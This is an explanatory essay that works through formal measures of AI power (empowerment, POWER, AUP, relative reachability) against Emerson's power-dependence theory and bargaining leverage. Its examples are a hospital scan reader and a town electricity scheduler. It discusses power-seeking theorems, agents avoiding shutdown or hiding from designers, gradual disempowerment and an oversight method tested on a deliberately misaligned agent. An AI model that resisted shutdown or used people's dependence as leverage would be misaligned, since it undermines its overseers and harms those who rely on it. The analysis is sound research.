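# How an AI's leverage can grow while its own options stay the same: worked cases

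## Power as options and power as others' dependence

AI safety research usually defines an AI system's power as its ability to bring things about. The best-known formal measures of that ability start from the system's own options, meaning the situations it could reach or the goals it could achieve if it acted as well as possible. In an older idea from sociology, one party has power over another to the extent that the other needs what the first supplies and cannot easily get it elsewhere. The two kinds of power often grow together, since people tend to come to need a very capable system. But when people lose their alternatives to a system that has itself stayed the same, its power grows only in the second sense.

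Suppose a group of hospitals pays for an AI system to read medical scans. Last year a rival company sold a system about as good, the group's own radiologists read enough scans to stay in practice, and a public reading centre in the next city could take the overflow. If the supplier had asked for double the fee, or for patient records to train on, the managers would have refused and gone elsewhere. Since then the rival has left the market, the radiologists have fallen out of practice and the reading centre has closed. The AI system still reads the same kinds of scans with the same accuracy, and it has gained no tools or permissions. Yet the managers now accept terms they would have refused a year ago, because refusing would leave patients without a diagnosis.

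### Power as the ability to achieve goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which philosophers call the dispositional view. On this view, money is power because it helps with so many goals, and a person in restraints has little power because they cannot achieve most goals. The paper quantifies this ability using a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a changing world.

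A *state* in such a model is a complete description of the situation at one moment. For the scan reader, it would record which scans are waiting and which reports have gone out. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as reading the next scan, passing it to a radiologist or doing nothing. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A *reward* function represents a goal by assigning a number to each state, or to each action in a state. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines a *policy*, the agent's complete rule of behaviour, as a mapping from states to actions. The *discount* factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count now. At 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives in one step and 8.1 if it arrives in two.

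The optimal value of a state for a given reward function is the total discounted reward that the best possible policy would earn from there on average. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) call this attainable utility in *Conservative Agency*. It measures how well the agent could do at one goal. POWER, the measure in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, is a normalised average of optimal value over many reward functions, so it measures how well the agent could do at goals in general. Empowerment is defined without goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe it as the capacity, in bits, of the channel from an agent's actions to future states, which is roughly a measure of how many different futures the agent could reliably select. Relative reachability compares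 the states an agent can still reach with those it could have reached from some baseline.

All of these measures are calculated from the AI's *option set*, the outcomes it can bring about by its own actions, given how the world and other agents behave. An *option-based measure* is any measure of power calculated from this set.

Measuring an AI's power by its options makes sense because Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. These environments include many where someone can shut the agent down. A designer can therefore predict something about a future system's behaviour without knowing its goal, at least if the system acts optimally. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude from this that recognising an AI that is amassing power requires a way to measure power.

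A Markov decision process has one agent, and everyone else is part of the environment, so the hospital managers enter the model only through the transition rule. Their growing need for the AI enlarges its option set if the AI's actions include demanding patient records and the managers give way to those demands, but not if the rule covers what happens to scans and leaves out how managers respond to such demands.

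### Power as the other party's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power is a property of a social relation and not an attribute of an actor. X may dominate Y and take orders from Z, so calling X powerful without saying "over whom" is, in Emerson's word, vacant. On this view, sociologists who set out to find the powerful people in a community were asking a badly formed question.

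Emerson's theory starts with how much actor A depends on actor B. That dependence grows with A's investment in goals that B helps A reach (Emerson calls this "motivational investment") and shrinks as those goals become easier for A to reach elsewhere. The time, money and effort needed to use an alternative also count, so a rival scan reader that takes a year to install reduces the hospitals' dependence only a little. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies the theory to AI systems that keep track of a user's commitments and preferences. A user who cannot take that history to another provider loses it by leaving, and so depends more on the present system, however many others are on sale.

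Emerson then defines the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. This power is a potential that shows only when A demands something B would rather refuse, so a supplier that has never asked for anything may have a great deal of it. The demand doesn't have to concern the thing supplied. In Emerson's example, someone who depends on another person for love and respect may let that person draw them into crime. Similarly, hospitals that depend on a supplier to read their scans might hand over patient records if the supplier demanded them.

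The equation Pab = Dba joins the two definitions. It means that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. Each party usually needs something from the other, so B also has power over A, given by Pba = Dab. A's power advantage is Pab minus Pba. If A and B depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but each still has power over the other. For example, two people who need each other desperately can each get the other to do a great deal.

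A third party can therefore shift the balance of power between two others who have not changed. Emerson imagines two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with. A third child moves in and makes friends with A but not with B. A now depends less on B, and Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate their games. A's power over B has not changed, since B still has no other playmate, but A has gained an advantage because B's power over A has fallen. The hospitals are closer to Emerson's example of a home builder, who depends more on a loan agency when the builder badly wants the house and less when other agencies will lend. If the other agencies close, the remaining one gains power over every builder in town, even though it has no more money to lend than before.

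Emerson's account measures dependence only loosely. It gives the direction in which investment and availability move dependence, but Emerson left the exact function to empirical work and held that no single operational definition is the proper one. Pab = Dba cannot be tested by itself, because Emerson adopts it as a premise, but its consequences can be. Emerson reports from two experiments that people conformed to a group more when they had more invested in it, and less when other groups accepted them. Those results support the direction of both effects in small groups of people, but they do not show how much more a person concedes after losing an alternative.

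Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes "power-to", the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, from "power-over", the ability to get someone to do what they otherwise would not. Option-based measures concern power-to, while Emerson's theory concerns power-over and adds an account of where it comes from. Bales points out that the usual argument for expecting AI systems to seek power is about power-to, which one party can gain at nobody's expense. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes richer, and the patients become able to do more too. Concluding that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it therefore requires a further premise, which is easy to miss because the quick version of the argument uses "power" in both senses.

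Bales mostly asks how an AI with a great deal of power-to might come to hold power over people. In the hospitals' case, power-over grows without any prior gain in power-to. Whether the managers have been wronged is a separate question. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who has considerable power over a team and uses it for the players' good, with their consent. Power-over is domination only when it is illegitimate, and people disagree about whether power that benefits those subject to it can count as domination. That disagreement applies to the hospitals, which are still better off paying the new price than leaving the scans unread.

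### Bargaining, and what happens if it fails

Bargaining theory offers a way to measure dependence. Each party to a negotiation has a *disagreement payoff*, which is what it gets if there is no deal. Suppose two firms can earn 100 together and nothing apart. John Nash's solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs, so each firm takes 50. If one firm has a standing offer of 40 from somebody else, it takes 70, because (x − 40)(100 − x) is largest at x = 70. If the offer lapses, its share drops back to 50, although neither firm has become better or worse at its work.

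The hospitals' disagreement payoff is the care they could give next month without the AI system. Last year that care would have been close to normal, and now it would be much worse. *Leverage* is the largest concession per period that people would make to keep the AI's service, and it grows as their disagreement payoff falls.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) requires only three conditions for applying bargaining theory to humans and AI: the parties can have distinct preferences, each can affect the other's payoff, and the division of resources depends on what each would get if cooperation stopped. The parties don't have to negotiate explicitly, and Mohseni infers preferences from behaviour without any claim about what goes on inside the system. Where the AI is a tool with no goals of its own, the other party is whoever controls it. This is surely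 the hospitals' position with the scan reader, so "the AI's leverage" there means the leverage someone gains by controlling its service.

A disagreement payoff is easily confused with other counterfactuals in the literature. Researchers who penalise AI systems for side effects often compare the world with an *inaction baseline*, the state it would be in had the agent done nothing. This avoids penalising the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Turner and colleagues, in *Conservative Agency*, prefer a stepwise version, which at each step compares acting with doing nothing from that point. They prefer it because an agent held to the plain inaction baseline might rescue a vase from disposal, collect its reward, and then dispose of the vase anyway to match the baseline.

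Mohseni uses a *no-interaction baseline*, which is each party's situation in the absence of the other. For the hospitals, that is a world in which radiologists have read scans every day and kept their skill. The hospitals' disagreement payoff is what they get if the AI stops after reading the scans for a year, which leaves them worse off than if they had never signed the contract. Bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement payoff, so an agreement can be peaceful and acceptable to both sides, as Mohseni stresses, and still leave the weaker one worse off than if the two had never met. In Mohseni's model, the disagreement payoff falls below the baseline because of fighting, or because the weaker party loses land, energy and materials to the AI in competition. Disuse of a skill can have the same effect without any conflict.

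### Losing influence without a seizure of power

Much of the worry about AI takeover concerns systems that seize power, and option-based measures suit that worry well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose power without any seizure. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and thought. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes, for example, has more reason to keep them productive and reasonably content than a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or minerals. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less, and this weakens both people's explicit controls, such as voting, and the tendency of institutions to serve them unprompted.

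In Emerson's notation, Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with institutions becoming less dependent on people, which lowers people's power. In the hospitals' case, which falls under the companion equation, people become more dependent on an AI, which increases the power of whoever controls the service. The two changes can easily happen together, because a hospital that stops employing radiologists it no longer needs also loses its alternative to the AI.

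Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that people may keep the authority and the ability to stop a system and still lack a workable alternative to it. The managers may therefore depend on the system even though they can cancel their contract on any working day. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may retain replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The hospitals were in roughly that position last year. Keeping such options costs money, though. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous systems. If those teams win on speed or price, a hospital that keeps its radiologists in practice will have a monthly expense that its competitors don't.

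Some writers doubt the gradual scenarios. Barnett, whose argument Mohseni cites, holds that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. This concerns whether anyone would use a power advantage, not how large the advantage is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That may count against Kulveit and colleagues, whose account relies on incremental improvements in what AI can do. It does not apply to the hospitals, which lost their alternatives while the AI's capability stayed the same.

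## Setting up the example and measuring the AI's options

The hospitals' case has no figures to calculate with, so this section uses a simpler one, in which an AI schedules a town's electricity supply. Each period, the AI decides which generators run, when the batteries charge and which large users draw power at which hours. This service is worth 100 per period to the town. The unit could be thousands of dollars a day, as long as it stays the same throughout.

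Three others could do the job, but less well. A rival AI's service would be worth 90, the town's human dispatchers' 60 and a regional backup centre's 30. If the AI stops, the town uses the best alternative it has left, which at the start is the rival. The three values shouldn't be added together, because the town needs only one scheduler at a time. While the rival is available, the dispatchers and the backup centre are only fallbacks.

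The AI can run plan A, plan B or plan C, or it can withhold its service. The plans might favour low cost, clean generation and spare capacity, and for simplicity the town values each at 100. Each of the four actions always leads to its own outcome in one step, which is one period, and the AI senses without error which outcome holds. An outcome lasts as long as the AI repeats the action, and the AI can move from any outcome to any other in one step, so none of its choices is permanent.

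The model is a Markov decision process with four states, one for each outcome. One state is "service withheld", regardless of who does the scheduling in the meantime. A real scheduler would choose among far more plans and work from noisy readings, but with four outcomes and no uncertainty, anyone can check the calculations by hand and see which assumption produces each number.

The four measures come from papers published between 2005 and 2021. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still use all of them, mostly in modified forms and sometimes for new purposes.

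### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a utility function that would work for any agent with sensors and a way to act, so that designers would not have to write and adjust a new one for each case. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without imagining their whole lives with and without it. Being prepared is generally better than being unprepared, and empowerment measures how prepared an agent is.

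The number is the capacity of the channel from actions to later sensor readings:

empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the action and S is the next sensor reading. H(S) is the entropy of S, or how uncertain the reading is, in bits, before the action is known. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference, I(A; S), is the mutual information between A and S. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could assign probabilities to its actions.

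In the electricity example, the action fully determines the outcome, so H(S | A) is 0. H(S) is largest when the AI takes each action a quarter of the time, which gives −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2, so the AI's empowerment is 2 bits. Someone could use the town's electricity schedule to send any one of four messages per period. Salge and colleagues derive the general rule that, in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor states the agent can reach.

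Because of the maximum, empowerment depends on what the AI could do, not on what it does. An AI that has run plan A every day for ten years still has 2 bits. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, drop the maximum. Their "effective empowerment" is the information that an agent's actions carry about later states when the agent behaves as it normally does. The AI that always runs plan A scores 0 on this measure. The change suits their purpose of gauging the general capability of language-model agents without writing a benchmark full of goals. In text versions of a grid maze and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly, their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values. Effective empowerment also rose and fell with average task performance in the games and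 in web-browsing and tool-use environments. The original version fits a supplier's power better, because a threat to withhold can work without being carried out.

The 2 bits also depend on what the modeller lets the AI sense. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the sensor as a filter that selects which parts of the future the agent seeks to control. If the AI sensed only whether it was serving the town, the three plans would look alike and its empowerment would be 1 bit. If, in addition to the original four outcomes, it could set an indicator lamp in the control room to any of four colours and see the result, it would have 16 distinguishable outcomes and 4 bits, although nobody cares about the lamp. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who test empowerment as a measure of human power, prove more generally that an agent can have any amount of empowerment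 over things that are useless for every goal it might hold.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues considered whether minimising an agent's empowerment might prevent side effects. Their intuition was that an agent with more control tends to cause larger ones. Turner and colleagues objected in *Conservative Agency* that the result depends too much on how the modeller encodes the actions.

The horizon is another choice. Salge and colleagues describe a version in which the agent fixes a sequence of actions in advance and reads its sensor only at the end. The electricity AI has 64 possible sequences over three periods, but each ends in one of the same four outcomes, so the answer is still 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count the whole path, so three periods allow 64 distinguishable histories, or 6 bits. They also let later actions respond to what the agent has already sensed, which makes no difference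 in a deterministic world.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to any stretch of time and proves that an agent's empowerment equals the plasticity of its environment, meaning how much the environment's signals respond to the agent. The AI's 2 bits therefore also measure how much the signals from the town's electricity system respond to the AI.

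### POWER

Several writers had speculated that intelligent agents would tend to seek power, and Turner and colleagues needed a number for the power available in each state before they could prove anything about it. The optimal value of a state, averaged over many reward functions, was the natural candidate, but it had two faults. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer affect, and it usually grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. POWER removes both:

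POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the current state, γ the discount factor, R(s) the reward for being in s, and V* the optimal value. E is the average over the distribution of reward functions the modeller chooses.

We start with one reward function, which assigns 0.3 to plan A's outcome, 0.9 to plan B's, 0.5 to plan C's and 0.2 to the outcome of withholding. Suppose plan A is running. The best policy is then to switch to plan B and stay there. With a discount of 0.9, this policy earns 0.3 now and 0.9 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.1 from later periods, so V* is 8.4. Subtracting the current 0.3 and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.9, the reward for plan B's outcome.

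The formula always returns the highest available reward when the agent can reach the best outcome in one step and stay there. More generally, Turner and colleagues' Proposition 5.4 states that POWER can never exceed the average of the highest reward, and that it equals that average if the agent can reach every state in one step with certainty and can stay in any of them. The electricity AI meets both conditions, so its POWER equals that average.

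At any discount factor, the AI's POWER reduces to the average of the highest of four rewards, each drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The chance that all four are at most x is x⁴, so this average is 1 minus the integral of x⁴ from 0 to 1, or 1 − 1/5 = 4/5. With n outcomes, POWER would be n/(n + 1), so losing the ability to withhold would leave the AI with three outcomes and a POWER of 3/4. If the AI's first choice were permanent, its POWER would fall to 1/2 once it had chosen, because only a single random reward would remain available.

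The uniform distribution is the modeller's choice, and other distributions give other values. If each reward were 0 or 1 with equal probability, POWER would be 15/16, since the AI could get a reward of 1 unless all four rewards were 0. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution concentrated on a single state gives that state maximal POWER, even if the state is shutdown. The figure of 4/5 is therefore useful mainly for comparing two states or two dates under the same distribution.

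POWER also depends on how finely the modeller divides the world. If every combination of a plan and a lamp colour had its own independent reward, the lamp would raise the AI's POWER to 16/17. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection on a similar observation. In Turner and colleagues' theorem, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown because it is a single state with no way out. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can move among but never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. Either agents would go there, and designers have an easy remedy for power-seeking, or they would see that the states are much alike, and counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

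This is a good objection to forecasts of what an AI will do, but POWER can still describe what an AI could do. Thorstad adds, much as Bales does, that an agent with high POWER need not disempower anyone, since its goal might be to save the whales. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that the theorems rest on substantial assumptions about the situations an agent faces, but still finds something right in the idea that power is useful for most goals. It argues that such results are more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which is far beyond the reach of a town's scheduler with four options.

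### The AUP penalty

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary rewards. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues consider a designer who has written the wrong reward function and will correct it after seeing the results. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already wrecked expensive equipment. The researchers hope that preserving the robot's ability to pursue the auxiliary rewards will also preserve its ability to pursue the right reward. The auxiliary rewards can be random, and in the paper's small grid worlds, five such rewards were enough to steer an agent away from side effects such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner.

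The penalty for action a in state s is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted total of auxiliary reward i that the agent would earn if it took action a in state s and then maximized that reward. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and the sum runs over all auxiliary rewards.

For the electricity AI, doing nothing means withholding. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, assume that doing nothing has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step, and a scheduler schedules nothing while it is off. Each outcome has one auxiliary reward, which equals 1 in every period when that outcome holds and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9.

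Under the reward for plan A's outcome, if plan A is already running, the AI can keep it running and collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From any other outcome, it gets nothing this period and switches to plan A, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. So the AI starts the next period with a prospect worth 10 if it chooses plan A now and 9 if it withholds, or 9 and 8.1 respectively after discounting. The same reasoning gives the other rows of the table, which leaves out the current period's reward because it is the same in both columns.

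| Outcome that the auxiliary reward pays for | If the AI runs plan A now | If the AI withholds now | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Plan B | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Plan C | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Service withheld | 8.1 | 9 | 0.9 |

The AUP penalty for plan A is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. Plans B and C have the same penalty by symmetry, and withholding has a penalty of 0 because AUP compares it with itself. All of the 1.8 comes from delay, because running plan A puts the AI one period closer to one outcome and one period further from another. If the AI's choices were permanent, one column would hold a 9 and the other a 0, so each 0.9 would become a 9 and the penalty would be 18.

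Half of the 1.8 is a gain, since running plan A makes the AI better at reaching plan A's outcome. A penalty on losses alone would therefore be 0.9. Turner and colleagues deliberately count gains too, because an agent that expects its designers to shut it down could improve its prospects on every auxiliary reward by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that.

In use, the agent subtracts a scaled version of the penalty from its task reward. The sum of the Q-values for doing nothing is one of the scales Turner and colleagues suggest. The third column adds up to 33.3, and the current period contributes 1 because exactly one outcome always holds, so the scale here is 34.3. With their default weight of 0.67, the AI would lose about 0.035 in reward in a period when it ran plan A. The unscaled 1.8 is easier to follow from case to case.

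The choice of baseline matters more. It seems odd to penalise an AI for continuing a service and to treat withholding it as harmless. The convention makes sense for a robot that has just arrived in a factory, but less for a service that people already use. A modeller could instead use "keep the present plan running" as the baseline. If plan A were already running, continuing it would then have a penalty of 0, and withholding would have a penalty of 1.8.

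The penalty also depends on the timing of the comparison. Turner and colleagues suggest catching delayed effects by letting the agent do nothing for several more steps before making the comparison. In the electricity example, both branches would then end with the service withheld, so the penalty for plan A would disappear.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) allow the baseline to be either a designated "do nothing" action or the action that scores lowest on some known measure of harm. They adapt the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, which might be smaller models or simple checks. The penalty grows as an action's scores move further from the baseline action's, and its weight rises after each observed failure and falls when things go well. In their experiments, weaker overseers constrained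 a stronger coding agent that had been deliberately misaligned, and the method substantially reduced ethical violations in text-based games with little loss of reward. However, the overseers can score anything, and if their scores don't track what the agent itself could attain, the penalty keeps the form of AUP but no longer measures the agent's options.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues also wanted to prevent side effects without listing them all. An agent crossing a room should go round a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs, so they weigh a penalty for disruption against the reward for the task. Earlier methods penalised an agent for making its starting state unreachable. That gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since either way the agent can never restore the room. Relative reachability takes an average over all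 states, so the penalty grows with the damage:

penalty = (1/n) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

In this formula, s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, n is the number of states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach state x from s. In the undiscounted version, R(s; x) is the highest probability of ever reaching x from s. Because of the max, the formula counts only losses in reachability relative to the baseline.

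The electricity AI can still reach all four outcomes with certainty after either running plan A or withholding. Every R is 1 and every difference is 0, so the penalty is 0. The penalty is the same whether the modeller compares with the starting state or with either kind of inaction. AUP gave 1.8 for the same action because it discounts, while undiscounted reachability does not depend on how long it takes to reach an outcome. With a discount of 0.9 per step, running plan A would lower the reachability of the withheld outcome from 1 to 0.9, and the average loss over the four outcomes would be 0.025. If the AI's choices were permanent, plan A would make the withheld outcome unreachable, and the undiscounted average loss would be 1/4.

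The choice of baseline can change an agent's behaviour in environments where some events can't be undone. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt if it compares the world with its starting state, but not if it uses the inaction baseline.

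In 2026 relative reachability appears mostly as a forerunner of schemes that classify what AI agents do with software tools. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, give every tool one of four labels: pure computation, read, write or destructive. They train small language models to ask for confirmation before a destructive call. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes by what the agent could restore afterwards. Their draft register puts 115 of its 536 tools in the highest class, which includes sending information to outsiders. Neither paper calculates relative reachability, but both go beyond it by counting effects on other people. Kovalenko and Redchych label sending an email destructive because the recipients have read it, even though the sender's mailbox has only gained a message.

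### Withholding is one option, whatever it costs

None of these calculations uses the figures 100, 90, 60 or 30. Withholding contributes one of four sensor readings to empowerment, one of four random rewards to POWER, one auxiliary reward to AUP and one state to relative reachability. Those contributions are the same whether the town loses 10 per period when the AI withholds, as it does while the rival AI is available, or 100, as it would if no alternative were left. An AI that ran the town's ornamental fountains, with three displays and an off setting, would also have 2 bits of empowerment, POWER of 4/5, an AUP penalty of 1.8 and a relative reachability penalty of 0.

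Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that would not depend on any particular task, and Turner and colleagues wanted one that a designer could use without knowing the right goal. Including the town's losses would have defeated both purposes, so the formulas leave them out. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which looks for ways to make an AI protect the people in its care, observes that the futures attainable utility preservation protects are the agent's own options.

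Waghmare and Sufi keep reversibility separate from severity for a related reason. An action that someone can later put right may do serious harm in the meantime. If the town had no other scheduler, the AI could withhold for one period and resume in the next, and relative reachability would still be 0. Food that spoiled in the town's freezers would stay spoiled, but the model's four states don't include that loss.

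## Choosing how to calculate leverage

The AI's option-based measures used none of the figures 100, 90, 60 and 30, but leverage depends on them entirely. Call the value of the town's best alternative a, and suppose the AI, or whoever controls it, makes a demand that would cost the town c per period. Giving in leaves the town with 100 − c and refusing leaves it with a, so the town does better to give in as long as c is less than 100 − a:

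leverage = 100 − a

While the rival AI is available, a is 90 and leverage is 10.

This quantifies Emerson's idea of power as the resistance one party can overcome in another. If the town's resistance to a demand equals what it would lose by giving in, leverage of 10 means that the town would accept a loss of 9 but refuse a loss of 11. The demand might be for money, cheap electricity for a data centre or residents' meter readings. The calculation assumes that the town can put a figure on each. A council that would rather have blackouts than hand over the meter readings won't concede them at any level of leverage.

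The 100 is the value of the service before the town pays for it, so the AI's ordinary fee counts as part of the concession. Each alternative is valued after subtracting its price. If the rival charged 20 for a service worth 90, the town's alternative would be worth 70 and the AI's leverage would be 30.

Leverage is the most the AI's side could get from a deal. It could get nearly all of that by making a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, but in most negotiations the town can make demands too. Bargaining theory has two common rules for predicting the deal in that case, and they differ on how much an alternative helps. In the table, the AI's share is the part of the 100 that goes to the AI or its controller. The AI's disagreement payoff is always 0, meaning it neither gains nor loses if there is no deal.

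| Town's best alternative | Value to the town | Leverage | AI's share under an equal Nash split | AI's share under the outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival AI | 90 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Human dispatchers | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Backup centre | 30 | 70 | 35 | 50 |
| None | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Leverage and the Nash share both rise tenfold from the first row to the last. Under the outside-option principle, the AI's share rises only fivefold, and it stays the same when the backup centre closes.

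### The Nash split

If the AI's share is x, the AI gains x from a deal and the town gains 100 − x − a. Nash's solution maximises the product of these gains, which gives x = (100 − a)/2, or half the leverage. For example, if the dispatchers are the town's best alternative, a deal creates 40 more than the town could get without one, and each side gains 20.

An unequal version gives the AI's side a bargaining power p between 0 and 1, which represents advantages such as patience or speed. The AI's share is then p(100 − a). The split is equal when p = ½, and the AI's share approaches the full leverage as p approaches 1.

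Economists have proposed other solutions besides Nash's, but the choice doesn't matter here because all the well-known ones give the same split when two risk-neutral parties divide a fixed sum (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017, *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*). The split does depend on what the modeller enters as the disagreement payoff.

In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986), Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky analysed two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In one, the parties want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might break down. As these pressures become very small, the outcome of each model approaches the Nash solution, provided the modeller chooses the proper disagreement point. Suppose every refusal carries a small chance that the talks will collapse for good and leave the town with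 its alternative. The value of the alternative then affects what the town can expect from refusing any offer, even if the town would never choose to walk out. That value therefore belongs in the formula as the disagreement payoff, and the Nash column of the table applies.

### The outside-option principle

If nothing forces the talks to end, the town gets its alternative only by leaving. Economists had often treated such alternatives as disagreement payoffs anyway, which Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) call naive in *An outside option experiment*. Their analysis implies that an outside option affects the deal only if the bargainer would actually take it.

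To see why, suppose that the two sides take turns making offers and get nothing until they agree. Each values a payoff one round later at 99% of its value now. The side making an offer only has to give the other side what that side could get by refusing and making its own offer in the next round. If the side making the offer keeps v, the other gets 0.99v. The shares add up to 100, so v is 50.25 and the other side gets 49.75. As the loss from waiting shrinks, both shares approach 50.

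If the town has an alternative worth 30, the AI's side can ignore a threat to leave, because leaving would bring the town 30 and a counter-offer would bring it the equivalent of 49.75. If the alternative is worth 60, the town would leave when offered 50, so the AI's side has to offer 60 and keeps 40. It has no reason to offer more, because the town can't do better by refusing. In general, if the town's alternative is worth a, the AI's share is 100 − a or 50, whichever is smaller.

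The two rules differ because talks can fail in two ways. *Bargaining with Outside Options* (Binmore and Eguia, 2017) distinguishes *deadlock*, in which the parties bargain forever, from *breakdown*, in which one of them leaves for good. When the parties are free to keep making offers, the disagreement payoffs are what they would get in a deadlock, and the outside options only rule out deals that would make somebody leave. Binmore and Eguia think this describes wage bargaining much better than the usual practice of using the breakdown payoffs as the disagreement payoffs. An employer who announces a final offer can always receive a counter-offer, and few people believe such announcements.

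The assumption that both sides get nothing during the talks is unrealistic here, because a town can't leave its electricity unscheduled while it negotiates. Its dispatchers could probably take over from one day to the next, which would make 60 the town's payoff in a deadlock. The rival might insist on a long contract and so be available only if the town left for good. Splitting the difference over the dispatchers would give the town 80, but the rival's 90 beats that, so the town gets 90 and the AI gets 10. Once the rival has gone, the AI's share rises to 20. If the backup centre could also step in during talks, the later shares would be 35 and 50, as in the Nash column. Under this mixture of the rules, each lost alternative raises the AI's share.

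The outside-option principle is less reliable when the alternative is another bargainer, like the rival. In Abreu and Manea (2025), *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, a seller can trade with either of two buyers but has to bargain with either one over how much it gets. The town is in the seller's position, since it can make a deal worth 100 with the AI or one worth 90 with the rival. If nobody's behaviour depends on how earlier rounds went, the principle holds for patient bargainers and the town gets 90. If behaviour can depend on earlier rounds, the town may get anything from 50 to 100.

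The low outcomes occur, even with a rival on the market, when the town nearly always returns to the supplier it has just failed to agree with, so the two suppliers hardly compete. In the high outcomes, the AI's side accepts poor terms because refusing would send the town into a long and fruitless negotiation with the rival. Abreu and Manea show that ruling out extreme versions of both patterns restores the principle. They also find a narrower range of outcomes when chance decides which supplier the town talks to in each round. With these figures, patient bargaining would then give the town at least 70.

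### How people bargain in experiments

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the outside-option principle in the laboratory and found that it predicted deals well compared with the Nash split. Agranov and Elliott (2016) add in *Commitment and (In)Efficiency* that the pairs reached agreement, and that a player whose outside option was good enough to matter received a payoff equal to that option.

Agranov and Elliott ran their own experiment with small markets of two workers and two firms. Worker A could produce 20 with firm C, and worker B could produce 20 with firm D. A and D could instead produce 15, 25 or 30 together, depending on the market. When they could produce only 15 together, A and D earned no more than B and C, as the outside-option principle predicts and the Nash approach does not. When they could produce 25 or 30, they often paired up, which left B and C without partners and reduced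 the total produced. Such mismatches became less common when players could back out of an agreement at a small cost. In *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities* (1998), Binmore and colleagues also found that people with outside options often failed to reach efficient deals. The town might likewise end up with the rival after a hard negotiation, even though a deal with the AI could have left both sides better off.

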